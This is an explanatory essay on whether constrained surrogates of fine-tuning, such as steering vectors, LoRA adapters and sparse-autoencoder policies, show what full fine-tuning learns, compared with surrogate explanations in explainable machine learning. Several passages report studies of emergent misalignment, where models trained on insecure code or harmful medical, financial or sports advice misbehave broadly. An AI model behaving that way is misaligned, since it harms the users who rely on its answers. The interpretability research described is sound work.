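# When a restricted version of fine-tuning shows what full fine-tuning learns

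## What is a restricted surrogate of fine-tuning, and why train one?

Fine-tuning is the further training of a neural network after pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text. Developers use it to turn a general text predictor into an assistant, or to make a model better at mathematics. Full fine-tuning can change all of the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A restricted surrogate is a small or tightly constrained set of trainable numbers that researchers train instead, because they can interpret the result. They then use it to draw conclusions about what full fine-tuning learns.

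Researchers train a restricted surrogate because the changes made by full fine-tuning are hard to interpret directly. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open language model of modest size, has about 7.6 billion weights. Full fine-tuning produces a new set of values for these weights, and the differences between the old and new values are small, numerous and unlabelled. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, call such differences "not generally interpretable". The training data give some idea of what the model may have learned, but developers often keep the data private, and there can be too much to read through.

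Fine-tuning doesn't change every weight. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared public copies of models from before and after each stage of training. Training on written demonstrations left only 6 to 15% of the weights unchanged, whereas reinforcement learning left 68.5 to 96% unchanged. This is of limited help to someone trying to interpret the weights, because the changes are scattered over nearly every layer and matrix, and even 5% of a model the size of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is about 380 million numbers. Rounding also accounts for much of the lack of change. The usual 16-bit storage format cannot record a change smaller than roughly 1/256 of the weight's size, and *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) shows that most updates in reinforcement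 learning are smaller than that.

### Weights, activations and objectives

Weights stay the same from one input to the next once training ends. Activations are the numbers that the network computes from a particular input as it runs. A transformer, the design behind most current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries one vector per token, a list of perhaps 4,096 numbers, up through a stack of layers. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, write the work of one layer as two additions, leaving out some rescaling steps:

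x′ = x + attention(x)

x″ = x′ + feedforward(x′)

The attention block brings in information from other tokens, and the feed-forward block processes each token's vector separately. Each block adds its output to the vector instead of overwriting it, so at any depth the vector is the sum of the token's starting vector and everything the earlier blocks have added. This sum is called the residual stream. A weight change inside a layer can affect the model's output only through this sum, and a researcher can also influence the output by adding another term to it.

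Training also needs an objective, a quantity to increase or decrease. Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of each next token in a supplied answer. Preference training takes two answers to the same prompt and raises the probability of the one judges preferred relative to the one they rejected. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a reward function scores them (by whether the final number is right, for example), and training makes the high-scoring answers more probable. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) gives the supervised loss for a prompt x and a supplied answer y as −Σ log π(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁), where π is the probability that the model gives to token t after the tokens before it. The basic reinforcement update is closely related. It follows the gradient of the same log-probabilities, but for answers drawn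 from the model itself, and multiplies each answer's gradient by its reward R(y). All of these objectives score outputs without specifying which weights should change.

### The restricted forms

The simplest surrogate is a steering vector, s, which is added to the residual stream at some layer, changing h to h + s. The same s is added at every token of every prompt. Researchers have often computed such vectors by subtracting the activations on one set of prompts from those on another, but the vectors can also be trained. Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025), in *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, added one vector at the end of each layer and trained only these vectors, keeping the original weights frozen. The same vector can have different effects at different tokens, because later layers combine it with whatever else is in the stream. However, as Gröger, Wen and Brbić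 (2026) point out for their own version in *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*, any difference between the answers to two inputs is still computed by the frozen model, since the vector is the same for both.

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, acts on a weight matrix instead. At rank 1 it replaces W with W + b aᵀ, where a and b are trainable vectors. For an input x this gives

(W + b aᵀ)x = Wx + (aᵀx) b.

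The number aᵀx measures how far x points along a, and it sets how much of the direction b the adapter adds at that token. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (Meral, Oktay and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes a rank-1 LoRA as a steering vector whose weight depends on the input. The adapter is convenient to inspect because it has only one such number per token. One can list the tokens where the number is large and look for what they have in common, as Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025) did for a mathematical reasoning adapter in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*.

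LoRA of a higher rank r replaces W with W + BA, where B has r columns and A has r rows. The adapter now has r numbers at each token, and its parts are harder to identify. For any invertible r × r matrix M, replacing B with BM⁻¹ and A with MA leaves the product BA, and hence the model, unchanged. The update therefore doesn't determine the r separate directions unless the researcher adds a convention for choosing them. At rank 1, M is a single nonzero number, so only the scale and sign of a and b are undetermined.

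The last form relies on a dictionary that exists before the surrogate does. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that rewrites an activation vector h as a much longer list f, nearly all zeros, and then rebuilds h from it:

f = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc), ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec

ReLU sets negative entries to zero. Each column of W_dec is a direction in the residual stream, called a feature. Researchers usually have a language model label each feature, for example "code comments", based on the text where it is active. A surrogate can be a policy over these features. In *The Anatomy of Alignment*, Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025) use an adapter that takes in h at one layer, selects which features to raise or lower and by how much, and adds the weighted sum of their directions back to the stream.

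The following parameter counts are for a single 4,096 by 4,096 matrix or, for methods that act on the residual stream, a single stream of 4,096 dimensions.

| Form | Change | Trainable numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Steering vector | h → h + s | 4,096 |
| Rank-1 LoRA | W → W + b aᵀ | 8,192 |
| Rank-8 LoRA | W → W + BA | 65,536 |
| Rank-64 LoRA | W → W + BA | 524,288 |
| Full fine-tuning | any change to W | 16,777,216 |
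| Policy over 16,384 SAE features | h → h + mixture of features | 67,141,632 |

The policy in the last row needs one weight for every pairing of a feature with a dimension of the stream, plus an offset and a threshold for each feature. This makes it about four times the size of the full matrix, and with 65,536 features it would be sixteen times the size. It is still small compared with a whole model because it acts at only one layer. However, it is readable because it has to express every change in labelled features, not because it has few parameters.

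Even a tiny surrogate can be uninterpretable. Morris and colleagues trained as few as 13 numbers in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by reinforcement learning and came within 5% of full fine-tuning on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Their method multiplies the trained numbers by fixed random matrices before they reach the weights, so a reader can't learn anything about arithmetic from the numbers themselves.

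### Training on the objective or copying the tuned model

Researchers can also study the fully tuned model directly through model diffing, which examines how a model's representations and internal circuitry change during fine-tuning. According to *Diff Mining* (2026), existing methods either need too much computation or struggle with more complex fine-tunes. Goel and colleagues instead trained adapters that make a fine-tuned model describe its own changes in words. These adapters did well at naming hidden behaviours and at summarising newly learned news stories, but an adapter trained for one task was essentially useless for the other. A surrogate avoids part of the difficulty by keeping the change to the model simple from the start.

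There are two ways to train a restricted surrogate. An imitation surrogate is trained to copy a model that has already been fully fine-tuned. For example, in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) replaced a tuned reasoning model's feed-forward blocks with the base model's and ran a sparse, readable adapter beside each block. The loss penalised differences between this hybrid and the tuned model in output probabilities and in the residual stream. On their smaller pair of models, the hybrid without adapters had a different most likely next token from the tuned model 28.5% of the time. With adapters, the figure fell to between 9.2 and 13.6%, depending on how many features could be active.

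A same-objective surrogate is trained on the same data and with the same loss as full fine-tuning, without using the fully tuned model. Examples include the steering vectors of Sinii and colleagues, the rank-1 reasoning adapter and the feature-steering adapter. This approach is practical because the surrogate can be trained without running full fine-tuning. But it also means that no term in the loss trains the surrogate to match the fully tuned model it is supposed to explain.

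The distinction lies in how a surrogate is trained, not in its form. Meral and colleagues trained the same kind of steering vector for image generators in both ways. One set learned to copy the predictions of models already tuned by reinforcement learning through LoRA, and used no reward. It recovered 94.4% of the tuned model's gain over the base model at rendering requested text in an image, and 90.8% of the gain on a human preference score. The other set, the same-objective vectors, started from zero and trained on the reward alone, without the tuned models, and reached 104.6% and 103.6%. These higher scores are useful in engineering, but they don't support the claim that the vectors and the tuned models learned the same thing, because a surrogate that earns a higher average reward than the tuned model must produce different images at least some of the time.

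### The inference and its weak step

The reasoning from a same-objective surrogate to full fine-tuning can be set out as an argument:

1. The surrogate and the fully tuned model start from the same base model and train on the same objective.
2. The surrogate reaches a similar score.
3. Researchers can read the surrogate's parts.
4. Therefore, full fine-tuning learned those parts.

Papers rarely say this so directly, but some come close. Ferrao and colleagues call their adapter "a transparent proxy for observing the alignment process". Because steering vectors and full fine-tuning reach similar accuracy, Sinii and colleagues infer that reinforcement learning amplifies skills already latent in the base model. They acknowledge that this inference relies on the working assumption that a steering vector can only amplify what the network already contains.

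The surrogate and full fine-tuning often have only approximately the same objective. Ferrao and colleagues, for example, add a sparsity penalty to the adapter's loss, and for the smaller of their two models they train the adapter with a learning rate 250 times that of full fine-tuning. Labels for the surrogate's parts can also be wrong. The inference from the premises to the conclusion is the most doubtful step, because it further assumes that two updates which start from the same model and score alike on the same objective must work by the same internal changes. Training doesn't guarantee this. Full fine-tuning can make any of the many weight changes that produce the same score, including the majority that the restriction rules out for the surrogate.

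Suppose that longer working helps a model solve hard problems. A surrogate such as a steering vector might lengthen every answer, while full fine-tuning might teach the model to recognise hard problems and lengthen only those answers. The two would score the same on a test of only hard problems. A researcher who interpreted the vector would correctly report that it lengthens every answer, but that description would be wrong for the fully tuned model. The equal scores support only the weaker conclusion that a change as simple as the surrogate is sufficient for that score.

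The missing premise might still be true in some cases. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) establishes that weight changes and additions to activations are equivalent to first order, meaning for small changes, but warns that the equivalence may fail for large ones. There is also evidence that different updates can produce similar scores. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) describes an experiment by Shuttleworth and colleagues in which LoRA came close to the accuracy of full fine-tuning on six text-classification tasks, but added new directions to the weight matrices, nearly at right angles to the existing ones.

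Gröger and colleagues report an intermediate case, although they compare two restricted forms with each other rather than with full fine-tuning. Across 18 language models and 17 tasks, their constant vectors averaged an accuracy of 0.746 and a rank-8 LoRA averaged 0.745. They then compared the direction of each vector with the average shift that the separately trained LoRA applied to its inputs. On a scale where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones, the mean cosine similarity was 0.64, compared with 0.06 for a LoRA with random weights.

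## What would count as the surrogate having learned the same thing?

A surrogate and a fully tuned model can agree at five levels, and agreement at one level doesn't guarantee it at the next. Whether the constant vectors and the LoRA adapters of Gröger and colleagues learned the same thing depends on which levels have to match.

| Level | What agrees | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Loss | Average fit to the training data | Difference in training loss or reward |
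| 2. Familiar behaviour | Answers to new inputs like the training data | Recovery fraction, overlap of gains |
| 3. Unfamiliar behaviour | Answers to inputs unlike the training data | The same measures on those inputs |
| 4. Representations | Changes in the residual stream | Cosine between the two models' average activation shifts from the base |
| 5. Causes | The internal changes that produce the behaviour | Cross-intervention: find a cause in the surrogate, then add or remove it in the fully tuned model |

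Loss and behaviour concern output fidelity, or how closely the surrogate's outputs match those of the fully tuned model on stated inputs. Representations and causes concern mechanistic faithfulness, or whether the surrogate produces its outputs through the same internal causes as the fully tuned model. Fidelity is also one of the seven qualities that *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) uses to classify tests of explanations in machine learning.

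Two models can have the same loss and still give different answers, because the loss is an average over problems. Suppose there are two problems, each with one right and one wrong answer. One model gives the right answers probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, and another gives them 0.4 and 0.9. Both have an average loss of 0.51, but if each model picks its more probable answer, they solve different problems.

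### The recovery fraction and the overlap of gains

The usual summary of familiar behaviour is the recovery fraction, the surrogate's gain over the base model divided by full fine-tuning's gain:

recovery = (S_surrogate − S_base) / (S_full − S_base)

Suppose the base model solves 40 of 100 problems, the fully tuned model solves 60 and the surrogate solves 55, and both tuned models still solve the original 40. Recovery is then (55 − 40)/(60 − 40), or 75%. Recovery doesn't measure whether the surrogate solved the same new problems as the fully tuned model. If 9 of the surrogate's 15 new problems are among the 20 that full fine-tuning added, the two models together solved 20 + 15 − 9 = 26 new problems, and the overlap of gains is 9/26, or 35%.

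An overlap of 35% looks low, but two full runs may not agree perfectly either. Suppose that a second full run, with a different random seed, also solves 60 problems and shares 14 of its 20 new ones with the first. (The seed fixes random choices in training, such as the order of the examples.) The overlap between the full runs is then 14/26, or 54%, and we shouldn't expect a surrogate to agree with a full run more closely than another full run does. If the surrogate had picked its 15 new problems at random from the 60 that the base model failed, it would share 5 with the first full run on average, an overlap of 5/30, or 17%. The surrogate's 35% is about halfway between the overlap expected by chance and the overlap between full runs.

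The overlap is also lower because the surrogate solves fewer problems. Of the problems the surrogate newly solves, 60% are among the first full run's gains, compared with 70% for the second full run and 33% by chance. This share puts the surrogate much closer to the ceiling than the overlap does, so it helps to report both.

Meral and colleagues made a similar comparison for image generators. Among cases where the base model failed and the tuned model succeeded, their imitation vectors also succeeded in 91.4% for prompts about composing objects and 75.3% for prompts about rendering text. When the tuned model was sampled again from different starting noise, it succeeded in 93.3% and 71.6% of these cases. The vectors therefore reproduced the tuned model's successes about as often as the tuned model did. However, the resampling figures reflect only the randomness of sampling from one trained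 model, and a second training run might have differed more. The vectors also had the advantage of starting from the same noise as the images they were compared with.

The recovery fraction can exceed 100% even for a surrogate trained only to imitate the tuned model, because copying errors can raise the score as well as lower it. On one video model, vectors that Meral and colleagues trained without any reward recovered 111.9% of the gain. The fraction is also unstable when full fine-tuning gains little. If full fine-tuning solves only two more problems than the base model, one problem changes recovery by 50 percentage points.

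Net scores also don't show losses separately from gains. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) followed a model through reinforcement learning and found that only 64% of the problems it solved at step 50 were still solvable at step 275. The model couldn't solve the other 33 even with 2,048 attempts at each. On the 58 problems it solved at both points, it later produced only 31% of the valid solutions it had found earlier. In the invented case, full fine-tuning might have gained 30 problems and lost 10 while the surrogate lost none, and recovery would still be 75%.

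### Familiar and unfamiliar inputs

Models that behave alike on familiar inputs can differ greatly on others. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, an early language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. On new examples like the training data, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. They then tested the copies on sentence pairs with the subject and object swapped, such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor", where the first doesn't imply the second. Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0% to 66.2%. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), the more successful copies used syntax, while the others did something close to comparing the words regardless of order.

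Those copies were all trained by the same method, whereas *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* directly compares LoRA with full fine-tuning, on the task of labelling prompts as safe or unsafe and giving a reason. Averaged over nine seeds each, LoRA scored 82.7% on familiar prompts and full fine-tuning 82.6%. On harmless prompts that look harmful, LoRA wrongly flagged 29.1% and full fine-tuning 34.2%. On toxic prompts from the same collection, LoRA flagged 88.4% and full fine-tuning 93.0%. The fully tuned models were more inclined to call these prompts unsafe, a difference that didn't show up in the scores on familiar prompts. On a third set, of adversarially rewritten prompts, LoRA scored 69.0% and full fine-tuning 68.7%, so the two methods can agree on one kind of unfamiliar prompt and still differ on another.

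A comparison between a surrogate and a fully tuned model could measure how far each prompt is from the training data, to show where the two models begin to disagree. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) measures this distance by comparing the base model's activations on a prompt with its average activations on the training prompts. The paper studies emergent misalignment, which is broad misbehaviour that appears after training on a narrow set of harmful examples. In all twelve settings tested, prompts farther from the training data were less likely to elicit misbehaviour.

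The stage of training also matters. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, used LoRA to train models to write insecure code and tested them at intervals. In the runs that became broadly misaligned, the model had learned on average 93% of the coding task by the last checkpoint before the misalignment became detectable. A surrogate that learns slightly less than full fine-tuning could therefore perform similarly on the task but miss the broad effect. However, *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) varied the learning schedule to look for runs that were better aligned at a similar or lower training loss, and found no strong examples. The two results are compatible, since a model that has learned 93% of a task usually still has a higher loss than one that has learned more of it. They suggest that equal loss may be better evidence about unfamiliar behaviour in this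 setting than it was for the BERT models.

### Does full fine-tuning have one answer?

The BERT result is also a problem for the question itself. If some full fine-tuning runs learn syntax and others learn to compare words, full fine-tuning doesn't learn one single thing on that task. A surrogate that compares words would match some runs but not others. The accurate claim would then be about how often full fine-tuning learns a given strategy.

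Several studies have measured how much fully tuned models vary. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025) fine-tuned all the weights of RoBERTa-large, a model closely related to BERT, with five seeds on each of 13 tasks. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, accuracy averaged 85.05% and hardly varied between seeds, but two runs disagreed on an average of 5.2% of the questions. On COPA, a small set of questions about causes and effects, accuracy averaged 73.2%. Two runs gave the same answer to 67.6% of the questions, and both were right on 57%. Two models with that accuracy and unrelated errors would agree on about 61%, so the agreement between full runs, which is the ceiling for a surrogate, is barely above chance on COPA. This is partly because some seeds did much worse than others.

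Fine-tuning runs of equal quality can get different scores on a finite test set. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) reports on 1,000 fine-tuning runs each of a smaller and a larger BERT. For the smaller model, test error had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points between runs, but this would fall to an estimated 0.21 with an unlimited supply of test examples. Most of the apparent differences in quality therefore came from the particular examples in the test set. For the larger model the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so its runs did differ in quality. Because runs of equal quality can still make different errors, a ceiling based on individual answers is more useful than one based on average scores.

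There is less evidence for larger models because repeated runs are expensive. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) notes that comparisons across several seeds are rare. Mukherjee and colleagues compared two full runs on an 8-billion-parameter model that differed only in their seed. One run changed 60.5% of the weights that the other changed, compared with 36.7% expected by chance. This shows some consistency in which weights training changes, but it doesn't show whether the changes have the same effect, because two runs could change the same weight in opposite directions.

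Repeated runs of the same reinforcement learning setup can look consistent or inconsistent depending on the measure. *MLToolBench* (2026) reports success rates of 48.0%, 46.8% and 48.8% for three runs of a 35-billion-parameter agent trained only on whether it succeeded. *Why2Speak* (2026) reports +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110 for three runs with the same accuracy reward, on a test of whether a model's reasoning is faithful. The sign of the effect changed between those runs, and they varied by more than the difference between the two rewards under study. A researcher who ran the surrogate and full fine-tuning only once each could easily mistake such variation for an effect of the restriction.

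Surrogates vary between seeds too. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, trained LoRA adapters on the same data with the same settings and five different seeds. In the most extreme case, the proportion of unsafe requests the model fulfilled ranged from 0.73 to 0.82. A fair comparison therefore needs several runs of both the surrogate and full fine-tuning.

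### Comparing representations

To compare representations, one runs both models and the base model on the same inputs and averages the changes in the residual stream at a given layer:

d_full = average of [h_full(x) − h_base(x)]

d_surrogate = average of [h_surrogate(x) − h_base(x)]

agreement = (d_full · d_surrogate) / (‖d_full‖ ‖d_surrogate‖)

Identical behaviour on every input wouldn't guarantee a cosine of 1. Suppose one model adds s to the stream and the other adds s + n, where n has no effect on later layers, so the outputs are identical. If n is as long as s and at right angles to it, the cosine between s and s + n is only 0.71.

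Real updates can differ more than this. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) compared the directions learned from the same objective by rank-1 LoRA and by ReFT, a method that trains changes to activations directly. The average absolute cosines between them were 0.01 to 0.14, while two random directions in a stream of 4,096 dimensions would average about 0.012. The comparison used the directions built into each method, so the resulting average shifts could still be more alike.

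Gröger and colleagues rotated trained vectors away from their original directions and measured how much of the trained behaviour was lost, which helps show what a given cosine means in practice. After a rotation of 34 degrees (a cosine of 0.83), at least 90% of the gain remained. After 50 degrees (a cosine of 0.64), half remained. When they rotated the vector for one trait towards the vector for another, the angles for these same levels were only 13 and 26 degrees. The effect of a mismatch therefore depends on its direction as well as its size.

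They also found that full fine-tuning moves different inputs in similar directions. The average cosine between the shift for one input and the model's average shift was 0.90, almost the same as LoRA's 0.91. Each figure compares a model only with itself, so the similar values don't show that the two methods agree, and the two models could be moving inputs in unrelated directions.

### Comparing causes

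Even a cosine of 1 between average shifts doesn't show that the two models produce those shifts in the same way. Suppose a surrogate adds a vector b at every token, while the fully tuned model adds 2b at half the tokens and nothing at the rest. Their average shifts are identical, but only the fully tuned model has learned when to apply the change. Something like this is possible in practice. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) examined what LoRA adapters added at 40 tokens, half from a training example and half from an unrelated passage about the battle of Trafalgar. The additions nearly always lay along a single line, but an adapter can vary their size and sign from token to token.

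The average shift can also leave out most of what improves the model's behaviour. When Meral and colleagues added the tuned image model's average shift to the base model, they recovered only 21.5% of the gain in text rendering, compared with 94.4% for vectors trained to imitate the tuned model's outputs. The part of those vectors at right angles to the average shift kept 96% of their gain. So the five levels aren't strictly ordered, because a surrogate can reproduce most of the tuned model's behaviour with a very different average shift.

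Cross-intervention is a more direct test of cause. In the same image model, Meral and colleagues replaced the information that image tokens receive from text tokens with the corresponding information from the base model. The vectors then kept 20.5% of their gain in rendering text and the tuned model kept 26.4%, so both depended on the same route. When they instead gave the tuned model text information from the base model with the vectors added, it kept 95.2% of its gain. With vectors for a different reward, it kept only 44.0%. This is strong evidence that the vectors and the tuned model make interchangeable changes along that route, although the tuned model was itself a LoRA.

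Hu and colleagues ran a similar test on a language model. They identified about 5,600 features in their adapters that produced hesitation words such as "wait". Removing these features from the surrogate more than halved the length of its responses. Suppressing the same features in the tuned reasoning model also shortened its responses and only slightly reduced its accuracy. Both this surrogate and the image vectors were trained to imitate a tuned model, so a surrogate trained on the tuned model's own objective is less certain to pass such a test.

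### How finely should "same mechanism" be drawn?

Two models might use the same direction in the residual stream, the same circuit of attention heads and other components, or only the same concept. They can match in one of these ways but not another. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that removing one direction from a misaligned model's activations reduced its misaligned answers from 17% to 0.25%. Removing the same direction from models trained on other data eliminated 90% and 78% of their misalignment. By this test, the models share a mechanism. However, the cosine between this direction and the one that a rank-1 adapter writes into the stream was only 0.04. Later layers must turn what the adapter writes into the removed direction, and different models could do this in different ways.

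Haseeb and Tahir (*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, 2026) looked for components shared by three LoRA models, one trained on harmful medical advice, one on risky financial advice and one on dangerous sports advice. They ranked 368 attention heads in each model by how far each head moved the base model towards the misaligned direction. Three heads were in the top five for all three models. Replacing the outputs of each model's top five heads with those of the base model reduced misaligned answers from 38.9% to 22.9% in the medical model, from 50.7% to 12.5% in the financial model and from 41.7% to 11.1% in the sports model. Replacing the outputs of random heads from the same layers had much less effect.

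They then moved the outputs of the three shared heads from one model to another and measured the model's preference S for misaligned answers:

restored effect = (S_with donor's heads − S_with base's heads) / (S_unmodified − S_with base's heads)

A value of 1 means the donor's heads have as much effect as the model's own. The averages ranged from 0.59, for medical heads in the financial model, to 1.19, for sports heads in the medical model, so the heads are partly interchangeable. The test used only nine prompts, and much of the misalignment in the medical model remained after the replacement, so the rest of its circuit could be different.

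Sharing a concept is a weaker requirement than sharing features. Hesitation is one concept in ordinary language, but accounting for it in Hu and colleagues' adapters took thousands of features. Two models could both learn to hesitate through largely different features, and the same words would describe what each had learned.

How detailed the comparison should be depends on what the surrogate is for. If the aim is to suppress a behaviour in the fully tuned model, it is enough that removing the surrogate's direction from that model suppresses it. Predicting which new prompts will trigger the behaviour also requires knowing when the model uses that direction. A claim about which components training changed requires the surrogate's circuits to match those of the fully tuned model.

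### A sufficient change and the actual mechanism

A surrogate's high score shows only that its change to the base model is enough to achieve that score. We need evidence from the fully tuned model to show that full fine-tuning also makes this change and depends on it.

Gröger and colleagues split what LoRA adds into a constant part, which is the same for every input, and a part that varies with the input. On their 17 tasks, the constant part alone kept 85% of LoRA's gain. When they removed the constant part, the rest kept 61%, and two other ways of removing it left 84% and 75%. Either part is enough for most of the gain, so someone who had tested only one of them could reasonably have concluded that it was the mechanism.

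This redundancy also makes cross-intervention results harder to interpret. If removing a surrogate's cause from the fully tuned model has little effect, the model may not use that cause, or it may have another that can replace it. If adding the cause to the base model raises the score, that again shows only that the cause is sufficient.

The balance between the constant and varying parts of an update can change when the low-rank restriction is lifted. Gröger and colleagues repeated the test with updates that could change the adapted matrices in any way. For traits such as answering in a particular language or persona, the constant part alone kept 69% of the gain, compared with 87% for LoRA. Removing the constant part left 26%, compared with 39% for LoRA. The less restricted update therefore depended more on the constant part, but also needed the varying part for its full effect. A constant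 vector that reproduced the behaviour would have captured something the larger update used, but missed part of how it worked.

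## What has explainable machine learning learned about surrogates that match outputs?

Explainable machine learning tries to explain the decisions of models too complex for people to follow, which its researchers call black boxes. They have long done this by fitting simpler models, called surrogates, to the black boxes. Craven and Shavlik, for example, extracted decision trees from neural networks in 1995. The field usually judges a surrogate by its output fidelity, which is how closely its outputs match the original model's. It has gathered a good deal of evidence on how high that fidelity can be when the surrogate still misdescribes the model.

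### Building global and local surrogates

A global surrogate approximates the black box over its whole range of inputs. Suppose a bank uses a neural network to approve or refuse loans. A researcher runs the network on 10,000 applications and fits a decision tree to its decisions. The tree is a short series of questions, such as whether the applicant's debts exceed half their income, and each path through the questions ends in approval or refusal. The tree is an imitation surrogate because it is fitted to the network's decisions, not to whether the applicants later repaid.

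*Evaluating Explainability in Machine Learning Predictions through Explainer-Agnostic Metrics* (2023), which uses trees three levels deep, defines the fidelity of a surrogate g to a black box f as the share of inputs on which they agree:

fidelity = (1/n) Σ 1[f(xᵢ) = g(xᵢ)]

The term in the sum is 1 when the outputs match and 0 when they don't. For numerical outputs, fidelity is 1 minus the average of |f(xᵢ) − g(xᵢ)| / max(|f(xᵢ)|, |g(xᵢ)|). If the tree matches the network on 9,200 of the 10,000 applications, its fidelity is 0.92. If the network approves 90% of applicants, that is only 0.02 higher than the fidelity of a surrogate that approves everyone.

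A local surrogate covers only inputs close to one particular case. The best-known method is LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*. To explain a refused loan, LIME makes many altered copies of the application, for instance with a different income or debt, and runs the black box on each. It gives a copy x of the original case z the weight exp(−‖x − z‖²/γ), where γ controls how quickly the weight falls with distance. It then fits a simple model g, usually linear, by minimising

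L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

Here L measures how much f and g disagree, with each copy weighted by its closeness π to the original case, and Ω measures the complexity of g, such as its number of nonzero coefficients. The coefficients of g are the explanation. A large negative coefficient on debt means that more debt makes approval less likely for applicants like this one.

*Understanding surrogate explanations* (Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues, 2021) describes a trade-off between a surrogate's complexity, its fidelity and its coverage, which is the size of the region it has to describe. In a toy example, a tree with seven leaves matched 92% of a black box's outputs over the whole range. Over a smaller region, a tree of the same size could match a higher percentage, or a simpler tree could match the same percentage, but a surrogate that holds only for a tiny region isn't much use.

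The choice of region can also reverse the explanation. When Poyiadzi and colleagues fitted linear surrogates around a single case, one feature's coefficient was positive for the widest region and negative for the narrower ones. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) therefore advises researchers to report how they define the region, what fraction of test cases the surrogate fits acceptably, and where local and global surrogates disagree.

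Local methods also disagree about which inputs to examine. Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues compared several in *On the overlooked issue of defining explanation objectives for local-surrogate explainers* (2021). LIME samples around the case being explained, while another method samples around the nearest point at which the black box changes its decision. SHAP divides a prediction among the input features by estimating what each one adds to different combinations of the others. For one prediction on a standard census dataset, LIME and SHAP gave conflicting explanations, and a user would have no way to tell which to believe.

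### Does an explanation have to match the model?

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that explanations of this kind "must be wrong". If an explanation had perfect fidelity, it "would equal the original model", and nobody would need the original. Because its fidelity is imperfect, the explanation will sometimes mislead anyone who relies on it. She recommends using interpretable models from the start.

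The first part of this argument is true of outputs but not of mechanisms. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes "faithful surrogates", which must give the same output as the original for every input in a chosen domain. Such a surrogate could replace the original, as Rudin says, yet work differently. For example, one program might add the whole numbers from 1 to n one at a time, and another might calculate n(n + 1)/2. Their outputs match for every input, but someone who read the second program would learn nothing about the steps of the first.

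The philosopher Will Fleisher defends imperfect surrogates. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, sets out what he calls the rationalization objection as an argument:

1. The explanation model doesn't compute the same function as the black box.
2. The explanation model sometimes gives different outputs from the black box.
3. An explanation with both of these faults probably doesn't provide much understanding.
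4. Therefore, such explanations don't provide much understanding.

Fleisher accepts the first two premises and rejects the third, because scientists gain understanding from models they know are false. The ideal gas law treats molecules as if they never interacted. Biologists use a model that assumes an infinite population reproducing asexually to explain why vampire bats share food. Fleisher gives three benefits of these deliberate falsehoods, which are called idealisations. They make a model simple enough to grasp, mark some factors as unimportant by setting them to zero, and remove real influences that would obscure the pattern of interest. He argues that LIME has the same benefits. In one of his examples, LIME's linear model correctly showed that a classifier was telling wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, even though it was a false account of the classifier's calculations.

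Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, asks what separates good idealisations from bad ones. Her example of a bad one is a Dutch model of nitrogen pollution, which assumed that nitrogen spread only 5 km from roads but much farther from farms. This simplified the computation but overstated the farms' share of the pollution. The ideal gas law ignores interactions between molecules, but this is harmless at low pressure and high temperature, where they hardly affect the result.

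Sullivan proposes tests for whether an explanation e leaves out only what makes no difference to a black box b. The "map" test requires b(x) = e(x) for every input x, which amounts to perfect fidelity. The "elimination" test takes the features that the explanation treats as irrelevant, removes any subset Y of them from the full set X, and requires the black box to give the same decision:

b(X − Y) = b(X)

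Elimination comes closer to testing reasons because it intervenes on the black box itself. Sullivan knows of no experiment that implements it fully, and the evidence she reviews isn't encouraging. In one comparison, the best method agreed with the black box only about 85% of the time. Slack and colleagues also manipulated LIME and SHAP so that their explanations hid the feature that mattered most. Sullivan concludes that both methods are at risk of failing as idealisations. Fleisher accepts that successful uses may be rare at present, and claims only that there is no objection in principle.

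A steering vector is also an idealisation, because it represents fine-tuning as adding the same vector at every token. Whether it is more like the gas law or the nitrogen model depends on how much variation between tokens matters in the fully tuned model. This variation mattered too much to ignore for the traits on which Gröger and colleagues tested less restricted updates.

### Agreement on outputs, disagreement on reasons

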